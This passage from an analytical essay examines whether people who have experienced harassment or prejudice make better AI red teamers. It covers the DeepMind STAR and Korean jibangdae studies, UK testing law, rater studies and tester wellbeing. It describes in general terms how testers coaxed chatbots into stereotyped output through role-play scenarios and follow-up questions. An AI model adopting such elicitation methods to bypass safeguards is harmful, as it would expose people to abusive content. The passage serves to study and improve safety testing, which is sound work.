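The best reply is that a public exercise can have influence without going through the developer. Chowdhury and colleagues want organisations to take their findings to policymakers and the public, and argue that red teaming makes abstract harms concrete. This is a reasonable defence of inviting diplomats, because someone who has watched a model produce insults about a journalist in three languages will probably follow a debate on AI regulation differently from someone who has only read about such output. The defence would be stronger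 if there were an example of a government changing a policy after one of these events.

Chowdhury and colleagues also propose several safeguards to keep the exercise from being just for show. They want developers to have no control over it, encourage organisers to involve participants in writing the report, and recommend setting a date to check what the developer has done. These safeguards would help, but they depend on the organiser's persistence because the developer hasn't agreed to anything.

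The playbook also promises participants "a sense of empowerment and agency". People may well feel that, and the feeling has some value. But if nothing changes afterwards, they have felt influential without having any influence, which is more or less what the critics mean by theatre. An ineffective exercise is worse for a harassment target than for a diplomat, who loses only an afternoon, because the target may have gone back over the worst months of their life for it. Before any targets sign up, organisers should therefore be able to name the person who will answer the findings and the decision that the findings could change.

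### What British law allows testers to do

The law also limits who can test for sexual imagery. In Britain it is a crime to create, possess or distribute sexual abuse images of children, including AI-made ones, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A red teamer who tests whether a model will produce such an image therefore makes an illegal image if the safeguard fails.

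In November 2025 the government proposed a "technology testing defence" to deal with this. In his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), Home Office minister David Hanson wrote that the defence would cover AI tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology firms and child safety charities would be able to check models before release, but that some campaigners thought the government should do more.

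The defence is for authorised testers only. Hanson told the House of Lords that these "authorised persons" would work under strict conditions (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The UK government explains that the defence lets a minister permit relevant organisations to possess AI tools made for generating child abuse images, for purposes such as finding out what the tools can do.

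This defence would therefore not protect a survivor who wanted to run such tests at home. She would presumably have to work through an authorised organisation, and the terms of its permission would determine whether outside participants were covered. Large companies and established charities can employ lawyers to work this out, but a small survivor group probably can't, even if its members know more about the abuse.

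It is also a new offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed for child abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) provides some defences to this charge, for people who act to prevent or investigate crime and for people who assist the regulator Ofcom with its online safety work. A survivor who advised Ofcom might conceivably rely on the second defence, but she would have to prove it, and it would not cover charges over any images the generator produced.

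Not all of this is in operation. The generator offence was not in force when the bill became law. In July, the law firm DWF told police forces that parts of the Act still depended on further regulations (*Crime and Policing Act*, DWF). It is unclear whether ministers have authorised any testers yet.

These limits affect attacking the model far more than deciding what to test or judging the results. A girl whose abusers started from a yearbook photograph, as in the Tennessee case against Grok's developer, can explain that to a red team without anyone making an image. She can also help decide what the team should test, and she can judge written refusals. Authorised testers would have to run the attacks and judge any images.

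Consent makes the position somewhat different for images of adults. If an adult volunteered her own photograph for a test, the resulting image would presumably be consensual. But it would be cruel to ask a survivor of image abuse to let a model try to make a nude image from her photograph as a safety test.

A team without authorisation could try a harmless substitute. It could tell a model that the woman in a photograph, who is a volunteer, has objected to any changes, and then ask it to add a hat. The test would show whether the model respects a refusal, and nobody would need to make or look at a sexual image. It would be a rough guide at best, since a model might reasonably treat a hat as trivial and still refuse to undress anyone, or learn to respect a stated objection and fail when the user leaves it out.

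## What happened when people tested AI for prejudice against their own group?

Testing AI for prejudiced text is legally much easier than testing it for sexual imagery, because a successful attack produces offensive text rather than an illegal image. The DeepMind and Korean studies both tested for prejudice, but neither recruited people because they had experienced coordinated harassment. The DeepMind study, from January 2024, was large and compared members of a group with outsiders. The Korean study, published in 2026, was much smaller and measured how testers felt before and after.

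### Google DeepMind's STAR exercise

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes how 225 people held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed chatbot and tried to make it break its developer's rules. The chatbot is long out of date, so its failure rates matter little now, but the comparisons between testers are probably still more relevant because they are about people.

A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by randomly choosing which rule to attack, how aggressive to be, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking something up. If the rule was about hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a group defined by race, gender or both, such as Asian women. The tester chose only the topic. The random instructions spread the attacks more evenly, because people who can choose everything tend to repeat familiar ones. That let the researchers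 see, for example, that the chatbot was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men.

By design, members of the named group carried out half of the attacks on that group and outsiders carried out the other half.

Two raters then read each conversation, rated on a four-point scale whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and explained why. If their ratings were at least two points apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations and gave a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. Arbitrators usually agreed in part with each rater. A typical dispute was whether a story that depicts prejudice also promotes it.

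The raters normally belonged to the group under attack. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers also gave some conversations to outsiders. In-group members alone rated 59% of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, outsiders alone rated 24%, and both groups rated the remaining 17%.

| | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who judged the hate-speech rule broken | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
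| Raters who judged the stereotype rule broken | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Raters, both rules combined | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference between raters was significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes, and there was no significant difference between attackers.

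The combined figure for out-group raters is unreliable. It is 30% in the paper's main text, 39% in its table, and 38% in an appendix. The table is the better guide, but even 39% is odd, because a combined rate should fall between the two rates it combines, and both are 41%. The hate-speech result doesn't depend on this number.

### What the raters and attackers knew

In-group raters and outsiders tended to object to different things. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, which outsiders tended not to flag. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. They were also more likely to clear the chatbot because it had refused or added a disclaimer. A company that used only one kind of rater would miss some of the problems the other kind noticed.

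The instructions may have inflated the gap, however. The researchers told raters that members of a group are best placed to judge harm to it, and that the raters themselves seemed "best suited" to speak for the groups listed on the screen. Reading this may well have made them look harder for harm. The paper doesn't describe what the outsiders saw instead.

The attack results don't establish a difference between in-group and out-group attackers, but a p-value of 0.30 doesn't prove that the two groups attack equally well either. Based on calculations from the published figures, the data are compatible with in-group attackers being anywhere from about nine points worse to three points better at breaking the assigned rule. For breaking any rule, the range is roughly one point worse to 13 points better, so a useful advantage is still possible.

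Part of that possible advantage may come from how the attackers judged their own conversations, though. The raters considered only the assigned rule. The attackers themselves recorded whether the chatbot had broken some other rule, just after each conversation, so the 41% and 35% probably come from their judgments. If in-group members judge more strictly, they would report more successes even if their attacks were no better.

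The random instructions may also have kept insiders from showing what they can do. A tester who knew how people in an office exclude a colleague could make little use of that knowledge if the program told her to imitate a fact-finding user and try to make the AI break a rule on stereotypes. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that such tight instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest treating the instructions as a starting point.

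For harassment, STAR's main weakness is that it matched people only by race and gender, not by their experiences. All of them lived in the United States. One of the chatbot's rules prohibited singling out an individual for bullying, which is the closest the exercise came to harassment, but the comparison of insiders and outsiders covered only hate speech and stereotypes.

### How the Korean testers used what they remembered

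Kim and colleagues chose participants for their experience of prejudice as well as their membership in the targeted group. *Jibangdae* is a derogatory Korean word for universities outside the Seoul area. Graduates face the prejudice in job interviews and even dating, and it is hard to challenge because it looks like a fair judgement of merit. The researchers advertised on two online communities, one for professionals and one for students, and asked the 117 people who responded to describe times when the stereotype had upset them or made them uncomfortable. After screening out applicants with certain symptoms of trauma, they selected 20 people aged 19 to 38. Even so, two of the 20 rated the stereotype as not uncomfortable at all.

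After a 20-minute lesson on bias and red teaming, each participant spent 45 minutes attacking a chatbot they already knew, usually ChatGPT. They could use six templates, which the researchers had written about unrelated subjects to avoid suggesting particular attacks.

Most participants failed at first, then improved quickly after their first success by drawing on their own lives to fill in the templates. One, a private tutor, had struggled to find pupils in a competitive neighbourhood. Older students had told him that parents there wanted tutors from prestigious universities, and he had wondered how those parents talked in private. He therefore wrote a scene in which a parent interviews a tutor like him and then describes the tutor to a friend. Other participants used a job interview in which the candidate's regional accent slips out, a family meal with relatives from better universities,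 and a blind date.

Participants also used remembered feelings as a guide. If an answer hurt the way a real remark once had, they took this as a sign that they were close to finding prejudice and asked a follow-up question. One participant said these questions occurred to him only because he understood the situation from the inside. Another thought people without that experience "can't ask deeper questions".

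Participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures. The average attempt took almost seven exchanges and the longest took 26.

The 63% success rate has no comparison group, since no outsiders took part. Participants also chose which chatbot to attack and judged their own results, and the templates presumably account for some of the successes.

The answers participants objected to are more informative than the rate. Across 81 answers, participants and researchers identified 139 instances of harmful behaviour. In 35 of these, the chatbot assumed that regional graduates were inferior, and in 27 it described discrimination accurately but as something to be accepted. Participants also disliked career advice on overcoming prejudice through personal effort, which an outsider might have rated as sound.

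This insight may not be unique to insiders. In STAR, outsiders objected more often than insiders when a chatbot left prejudice unchallenged. The Korean study included no outsiders, so nobody can tell whether its participants noticed something that most careful readers would have missed.

### What 45 minutes did to them

The participants filled in psychological questionnaires just before and just after the attack session.

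| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Stigma consciousness (how much people expect others to judge them by the stereotype) | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem (how people regard their group and think others regard it) | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | 0.09 |

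The effect size is the average change in distress divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, an effect size of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of people felt more distressed afterwards, so the average did not rise just because two or three people became very distressed.

The results in the table's lower rows are less certain. The fall in collective self-esteem was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers tested many measures, so it could be a fluke. The evidence that personal self-esteem held steady is also weak. The published test results imply a small fall (0.27 in the table), which a study of 20 people would usually miss even if it were real.

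Participants' accounts help explain the rise in distress. Several felt that the chatbot spoke for society because it had learned from what millions of people wrote. "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me", one said. A man whose attacks all failed was ashamed of having tried so hard to get a machine to call him inferior, although he was one of the two people who had said beforehand that the stereotype caused them no discomfort. Others were relieved when an attack failed because they felt the chatbot had stood up for them.

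Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One said her heart was pounding, and she found herself accepting the chatbot's insults instead of arguing. Others felt tense, ashamed or drained, or felt that their future might not turn out well.

Yet 14 participants said 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. Many had rarely been able to talk openly about the prejudice, and some were proud of having succeeded. These responses don't cancel the distress, because people can value an experience that hurts them and may be reluctant to tell a friendly researcher that they regret it.

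The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of attacking one's own group from that of reading insults about anybody or doing a hard, timed task. Answering questions about stigma before the session may have made participants more alert to it. Kim and colleagues did not follow up with participants, so it's unknown whether the distress faded by that evening or lasted for weeks. Facing a stereotype about one's university, however painful, is also different from having strangers search for one's home address.

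### Whether insiders judge differently in other studies

No one seems to have repeated STAR's comparison of in-group and out-group attackers. Several teams have studied raters, mostly with social media posts rather than chatbot conversations, and their results are mixed.

The closest support for STAR comes from a study about disability. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate the toxicity of comments on a ten-point scale. Disabled raters gave comments prejudiced against disabled people an average of 7.07, compared with 6.01 from non-disabled raters. For harmless comments, the averages were 2.55 and 2.44. This suggests that the disabled raters were reacting to the prejudice and not just rating everything more severely. However, the researchers found many of the prejudiced comments by searching for posts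 that people had called out as offensive to disabled users, so disabled raters were likely to object to them.

Some of the prejudice took the form of praise. Disabled raters gave 9.67 to a comment describing autism as a gift that makes people smart, while the language model GPT-4 gave it 3.80. STAR's in-group raters were also quicker to object to flattering stereotypes. This agreement between two quite different studies is probably the best evidence that insiders notice particular things others miss.

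There is less support for the idea that insiders are generally more sensitive. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 Americans rated 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups, with three members of the relevant group and three outsiders rating each post. Insiders and outsiders disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, while insiders gave higher ratings to posts about Asian people.

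Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become so alert to prejudice against some groups that outsiders overestimate the harm. They treat the insiders' ratings as correct, which is reasonable for a moderation tool, but their data can't prove that the insiders are right. Adding insiders to a red team may lower the number of recorded failures as well as raise it, so a company shouldn't judge the value of its in-group raters by how many failures they report.

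AI-made images show a similar but smaller pattern. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate 1,000 images along with the prompts that produced them. When people rated how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 0.57. These probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when people estimated how harmful others would find the images. Perhaps people understand what other groups find harmful better than their own reactions suggest.

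Such differences are real, but a company can learn little from them about any one rater. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of ratings. No single characteristic, such as gender or ethnicity, explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people who rated the same item. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while any two raters disagreed on roughly a third of items. The group differences became clearer when the researchers averaged over many people.

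This is a problem for the usual way of including insiders. Adding one woman to a red team of four men mostly adds one person's opinions. The team would need quite a few women to learn what women in general would object to, and the same is true of harassment targets.

### The one large study that asked about being a target

These comparisons all group people by identity, but an older study also asked participants about their experiences with toxic content. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), 17,280 Americans each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Afterwards, 29% said they had been the target of toxic content and 77% said they had witnessed it.

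With other characteristics held constant, having been a target multiplied the odds of calling a comment toxic by 1.48, while having witnessed toxic content multiplied them by 0.78. If someone with neither experience would call 30 comments in 100 toxic, then by these figures a similar person who had only been a target would flag about 39, and one who had only been a witness about 25.

If this is right, experiencing abuse makes people judge comments more harshly, while witnessing it makes them more lenient. Kumar and colleagues suggest that witnesses may become desensitised, or may compare each new comment with the worst they have seen. Moderators see far more abuse than ordinary witnesses, so a company that relied on them to judge how a target would react might consistently underestimate the reaction, though the study didn't test moderators.

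There are two reasons for caution. People answered the question about their past after rating the comments, so someone who had just marked 12 comments as toxic may have been more likely to remember being a target. Also, "target of toxic content" covers both a single insult from a stranger and a harassment campaign.

A later analysis, *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), found less evidence that raters' characteristics affect their ratings. It re-examined these ratings and three other collections using a stricter method that accounts for some raters being harsher than others. In two of the collections, no rater characteristic had a reliable effect by itself. In samples from the 2021 data, having been a target affected ratings only in combination with the rater's view of technology's effect on society.

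That result is weaker evidence against the 2021 finding than it looks. Maurer and colleagues' model also included whether each rater thought the comment should be removed, which is close to asking about toxicity a second time. If being a target makes people more likely to want a comment removed, this question would absorb most of the effect. They also could use only about 16% of the data, and small effects are harder to detect in smaller samples. It seems fair to conclude that past abuse probably has a modest effect on how people judge comments, and that nobody knows how large the effect is for survivors of harassment campaigns.

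### A trial that nobody has run

One well-designed trial would resolve much of this uncertainty. It would compare three groups of testers: people who have been through coordinated harassment; people who haven't, matched to the first group by gender, ethnicity, age, occupation and public profile; and professional red teamers. If the targets did better than the matched group, their experience would be the likely reason, a conclusion STAR could not support. Comparing the targets with the professionals would show whether a company gains anything over its existing practice.

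The organisers would have to define a campaign in advance, for instance as abuse from at least 20 people over at least a week, with signs that they shared information. They should ask about it before the testing starts, to avoid the problem in the 2021 study.

Every tester would get the same number of hours with the same version of a model, such as the imaginary letter-writing assistant. Before using it, each tester would write three abuse cases. They would then attack two, one of their own and one drawn at random from another group's. This swap separates skill at choosing what to test from skill at attacking. If professionals succeed more often with the harassment targets' cases than with their own, the targets' strength is in choosing what to test. If targets do better than the matched group when both attack cases written by professionals, the targets' strength is in attacking.

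Raters shouldn't know which group produced each transcript. Organisers would remove names and personal remarks, then ask raters to guess the group. If the guesses were right much more than a third of the time, the blinding would have failed. Because targets and non-targets may judge differently, each panel should include both, and organisers should publish the two sets of ratings separately. They would also have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) points out that inconsistent ways of judging harm make red-teaming results hard to compare.

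The choice of what to count could decide the result. In this invented example, each group makes 200 attempts.

| | Targets | Matched non-targets | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 60 | 70 | 120 |
| Attack success rate | 30% | 35% | 60% |
| Distinct failures | 24 | 15 | 20 |
| Severe distinct failures | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Severe failures that no other group found | 7 | 1 | 3 |

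The harassment targets have the lowest attack success rate. But most of the professionals' 120 successes repeat the same few weaknesses, and the targets found seven severe problems that the company would otherwise have missed. The organisers should name the last row as their main measure before the trial begins, so that neither side can pick the row it prefers afterwards. Deciding whether two failures are distinct takes judgement, so two people who don't know which group found each failure should sort them independently.

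To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two of its three groups, the trial would need about 64 people in each, or 192 altogether. STAR had more testers than that, but it did not recruit enough Asian men and Hispanic men in the United States. Survivors of harassment campaigns will be harder to find and may have good reasons not to answer an advertisement. Screening for trauma would also exclude some of them, possibly including those who know most.

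For little extra cost, half of the matched non-targets could first read a briefing written by targets. If this half found nearly as many severe failures as the targets did, a company could get much of the benefit without asking dozens of targets to spend an afternoon with the kind of abuse they have been through.

The matched group may be the hardest to recruit, since only about a quarter of the women in the UN Women survey had not faced online violence in their work. Women who haven't faced it may write about safer subjects or have learned to say less in public, and a woman who has spent ten years avoiding harassment probably knows a lot about how it starts. The organisers could match people by subject as well as by follower count, but some of the matched group would still have this kind of expertise, so the trial would understate what the targets' experience adds.

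## What does the work do to participants, and what protects them?

A trial like this would ask harassment targets to help a chatbot produce more harassment. Content moderators review posts that other people wrote. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, describe how a red teamer may instead have to take on the persona of an adversary, such as an online harasser, invent a plan for that person, and then evaluate what the model produces.

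Suppose a test simulates a harassment campaign against a schoolteacher. A moderator would see the finished posts and typically spend less than half a minute on each. A red teamer has to work out what would frighten the teacher most, ask the model for it, and push for something worse if the first answer is too mild. Gillespie and colleagues quote one tester's motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work."

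### Why producing abuse might hurt the tester

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that taking part in abuse can harm people in ways that watching it doesn't. The main mechanism they propose is moral injury, the guilt and shame people feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. They also draw on a theory that people become distressed when they see a gap between who they are and who they think they ought to be. A tester who finds they are good at writing threats might see such a gap.

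Most of their evidence comes from acts far more serious than typing requests into a chatbot. US veterans who killed someone in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of anxiety and depression.

A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is a closer match to red teaming. Participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. Their bodies showed signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text. So people can find it stressful to hurt something they know can't suffer, though stress during an experiment isn't evidence of lasting illness.

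Direct evidence about red teamers is scarce. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red team AI systems, and interviewed 22. Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red teaming. It found that the better people were at red teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves for what they had made the model produce. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talked, then bring the language back to the team.

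When the researchers later presented their findings to 14 workers, moral injury was among the problems the group was least inclined to endorse. But only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so the vote mostly reflects the views of moderators and other content workers. Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge that red teamers in an early Anthropic study felt positive about the work. Moral injury is a plausible risk, but nobody knows how common it is.

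Pendse and colleagues compare each part of the job with an occupation that has had longer to develop protections.

| Part of red teaming | Comparable occupation | What can go wrong | What red teams might borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the abuser | Actors | A character's thoughts or symptoms carry over into daily life | A routine for leaving the role; a separate computer profile for testing |
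| Imagining who could get hurt | Mental health professionals | Compassion fatigue, in which people care less after seeing too many cases | Varied assignments; a sense of shared purpose |
| Recording the harm | Conflict photographers | Trauma from going back over the material | Limits on exposure; a personal list of warning signs |
| Reviewing output again and again | Content moderators | Intrusive thoughts, insomnia, depression | Support from colleagues; confidential care |

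These are analogies, and Pendse and colleagues did not test any of the borrowed protections on red teamers. Some would also suit harassment targets badly. One suggestion, adapted from acting, is for testers to picture the malicious user as a separate person they work alongside. That may help an engineer who worries about having a sinister imagination, but a woman whose harasser followed her for two years is unlikely to want to imagine working with him.

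### Red teaming as a job

In an essay without new empirical research, Gillespie and colleagues of Microsoft argue that red teaming is repeating the early history of content moderation. Social media companies first relied on their own engineers to judge harmful content, and those engineers often underestimated harm to women and minorities. The companies then passed much of the work to contractors, often overseas, and the public learned little about how it affected those workers.

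AI companies now use a mixture of employees, contractors and volunteers for red teaming. Employees have more job security but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request. Contractors may have no health benefits, and one person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues said that wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors". Volunteers get whatever protection the organisers choose to provide. Confidentiality agreements can also stop testers from talking about what the work is like.

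Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative. Companies may rely on minority staff in the same way, much as the Chinese online shop reportedly moved its review of AI-made pornography to women.

They also criticise the common practice of treating unused support as evidence that an event was safe. Organisers of the 2023 DEF CON exercise had therapists on call and took it as a good sign that nobody used them. But people may stay away because they feel ashamed or don't realise they need help. In the Korean study by Kim and colleagues, participants could request free counselling for a week afterwards, and none reported lasting distress. That result calls for the same caution, because the researchers apparently waited for people to come forward.

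### What studies of moderators have measured

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. On a ten-question measure of distress, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, compared with 17.2% of students in a British study the paper cites. About a third of the moderators reached a level associated with clinical depression.

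An earlier survey by the same research group found 34.6% in that range. It was open to anyone online who said they were a moderator, so people whom the job had hurt may have been more likely to respond. The newer survey's 80% response rate makes that less of a problem, although it covers only one company and leaves out anyone who had quit.

Scores also varied with how often moderators saw distressing material. Those who saw it daily scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and about 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less than monthly. The two less exposed groups differed by only about 0.2 points. This is mildly reassuring for people who would red team once or twice, but it comes from a single survey and can't show cause and effect.

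Other research suggests that hours of exposure are not the main problem. Zevo Health, a company that sells wellbeing services, describes a University of Washington study in which hours predicted moderators' mental health poorly, while workplace culture and avoidant coping (trying not to deal with the source of stress) predicted it better. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right.

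The most optimistic results come from an employer. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that offered them resilience training. Their average score for secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's trauma, stayed close to 21 on a scale of 10 to 50. But the study had no comparison group, and TaskUs screens applicants psychologically before hiring them. Only 131 of the 311 provided data at the last stage, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had quit.

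Moderators themselves are less satisfied. Of the 206 surveyed for UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, 81% said their employer needed to do more for their mental health. These results are difficult to combine into one estimate, partly because researchers agree little on what to measure, as *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) points out.

The one-in-four figure is a poor forecast for a volunteer who tests a chatbot for an afternoon, because most of the workers Zhang and colleagues surveyed dealt with content for 30 to 40 hours a week. Even the nine red teamers did so for a median of 15 hours a week.

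Yet moderators don't have to produce the abuse, and it usually isn't about them. Research on moderators covers the effects of months of exposure. The Korean study covers the first hour, and found that participants' distress rose sharply within 45 minutes. Neither is enough to predict how a harassment target would feel two weeks after a single session.

### Risks that apply to targets

Harassment targets face some dangers that other testers rarely do, though no study seems to have measured how often they occur. A target may relive the campaign against her. Kim and colleagues found that participants turned to memories they had previously avoided, because those memories made better attacks. A harassment target who did the same would be trying to make a model sound like the people who harassed her. The campaign may also be ongoing, so she might have to delete real threats on the same day she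 writes fake ones for a test.

Former harassers could also find out that she took part. Kiwi Farms users turned takedown requests into new episodes of their stories, and they would presumably do the same with news that a target was helping an AI company stop them. Leaving her name out of the report may not be enough. Our Wave, the nonprofit for survivors of sexual harm, wrote in April 2026 that it always removes identifying information before any content reaches an AI system. It also buys commercial licences that keep the data out of model training.

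Those rules are sensible, but they mainly protect survivors from AI companies and strangers. Harassers know the case almost as well as the target does. The people who wrote the 200 complaints about the nurse would recognise an anonymous summary of the case at once, even though it would reveal little to readers who had never heard of it.

The third risk arises once her case becomes test material. The company may generate thousands of variations on it, and raters she never meets will decide whether each one counts as harassment. Some may decide that it doesn't. A target who has already been told this by a social media company could find it very painful to hear it again from people she was trying to help. Organisers could combine several people's accounts into one fictional case, which would protect everyone better but lose some of the details that made each account useful.

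### Which safeguards have been tested?

Kim and colleagues used an unusually full set of safeguards, which they ran with a certified counselling psychologist. They did not test the safeguards separately, and no published study appears to have compared red teaming with and without any of them. Participants completed the second set of questionnaires straight after attacking the chatbot, before a meditation break and a debriefing. The rise in distress therefore happened despite the earlier safeguards, but the scores can't show whether the later ones helped. A third questionnaire at the end would have been an easy way to find out.

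**Informed consent.** The Korean advertisement warned of offensive content, and the researchers explained the risks again just before the session. Such warnings are standard practice, but their effect on distress in red teaming is untested. It is also hard for people to give informed consent to work when they can't predict how they will react to it. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that she had expected a really easy job, "and it wasn't easy".

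A briefing on how chatbots work might help people who, like several of the Korean participants, take a model's insults as society's opinion. Kim and colleagues cite research in which knowing about bias beforehand reduced its effect.

Gillespie and colleagues list a choice of topics among the protections that AI developers have described, again without evidence that it works. Letting testers choose conflicts with the random assignments that the DeepMind researchers used to spread attacks evenly. A compromise would be to let each tester rule out some topics and then assign the rest at random.

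Short sessions may protect participants, but the evidence is indirect. In *AURA*, content workers who went longer without a break also tended to sleep worse. Nobody has compared the Korean study's 45-minute sessions with sessions of 20 minutes or two hours. Organisers can't just ask participants how long is safe, because most participants in the Korean study wanted to continue.

One of the 20 Korean participants used the right to stop with full pay, ten minutes before the end. At least four of the five whose reactions worried the researchers continued to the end. The right to stop removes a financial reason to continue, but participants may still continue out of pride or a sense of duty. It's still hard to see a good argument against offering it.

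Researchers trained in counselling psychology monitored sessions live for distress and could end them. They recommended follow-up support for the five but apparently ended no session early. That may have been the right decision each time, but the study can't confirm it. Kim and colleagues doubt that such close attention would work on an industrial scale.

Monitoring has a drawback if the observer works for the company. Gillespie and colleagues warn that it can turn into workplace surveillance. In the survey by Spence and DeMarco, moderators who worried about the confidentiality of wellbeing services were more distressed, though distress may also make people worry more. An observer from an independent organisation, who tells the company nothing about individuals, would be safer.

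The Korean researchers used debriefing to explain that discomfort was a normal response. Pendse and colleagues recommend that red teamers also talk about how it felt to play the abuser, preferably in a space that the company doesn't run. Both approaches are untested in red teaming. Actors have long experience of debriefing, but an actor who plays a bully doesn't usually have to play someone who persecuted them in real life.

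Long-term follow-up is only a recommendation so far. Kim and colleagues call for it because reactions may appear late. Organisers would need to contact every participant, perhaps after a week and again after three months, instead of leaving a number to call. They should also have treatment to offer. Evidence from content moderation gives limited guidance on what kind, since Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used wellbeing services had less secondary trauma but not significantly less general distress.

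Kim and colleagues also recommend giving participants credit for finding safe answers, which nobody seems to have tried. In their study, participants succeeded only when the chatbot insulted their group, so a reply that defended the group counted as a failure. Counting good answers as findings would remove that conflict and could also help the developer. Participants identified only 41 instances of safe behaviour, of three types, and one complained that hearing the same safe answer repeatedly felt hypocritical. But testers might stop pushing once they get a pleasant reply, so organisers should record safe answers separately from the attack success rate.

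### The screening dilemma

The Korean researchers excluded seven applicants who reported at least one symptom on a trauma questionnaire's hyperarousal scale, which Kim and colleagues describe as covering disturbed sleep, emotional numbness, dissociation and hypervigilance. A research review cited by Spence and DeMarco supports this caution. It found that legal professionals with a personal history of trauma were more likely to develop secondary trauma at work.

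For harassment targets, the same rule could remove a large share of applicants. In the UN Women survey, about one in eight women reported PTSD linked to online violence. Excluding the 30% who had faced no such violence, the share is roughly 18%. More would have a single symptom without a diagnosis.

Screening out applicants for hypervigilance is especially difficult because the symptom may also be useful in this work. A woman who checks the history of every new account that follows her may be unwell, but she may also be the person most likely to notice how an impostor could use a chatbot. The most distressed people don't necessarily know the most, since someone who has recovered may remember the harassment campaign just as well and find it easier to explain. No study has compared what screened-out and accepted applicants could contribute, so it is unknown how much expertise screening excludes.

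Exclusion also denies people any benefit the work might bring them. The Korean participants said they had gone from relying on AI to questioning it, and several wanted to protect others, especially children, from what they had seen. Some had come to see a painful experience as a form of expertise. Kim and colleagues call this empowerment. Being treated as an expert could matter a great deal to a target whose reports nobody answered.

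However, the evidence for empowerment is weaker than the evidence for distress. The researchers measured distress with questionnaires before and after the task, but learned about empowerment from interviews on the same day. They had also introduced red teaming as a way to make AI safer, which may have encouraged participants to describe it that way. One participant, speaking about the pain, said that "these wounds have to accumulate" for AI to become more ethical. This attitude is generous, but organisers should worry about participants who hold it, because they may not stop when they should.

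Screening would be better used to help decide which job each applicant does. A clinician could discuss the options with them instead of applying a single cut-off. The options below are suggestions, and nobody has compared them.

| What the target does | What it avoids | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses scenarios or writes abuse cases | Producing abuse and reading the results | Follow-up questions that occur to her only during a conversation |
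| Judges the company's written policies | Most contact with abusive material | Problems that show up only in real answers |
| Judges a few edited answers | Long exposure and the worst content | Details that the editor didn't recognise as important |
| Advises a tester who does the typing and describes the replies | Writing the abuse and reading it word for word | Time, and the exact wording of the replies |
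| Runs prompts that somebody else prepared | Having to invent the abuse | Her own ideas for attacks |
| Attacks a case unlike her own | Some reminders of the campaign | Much of what she knows from experience |

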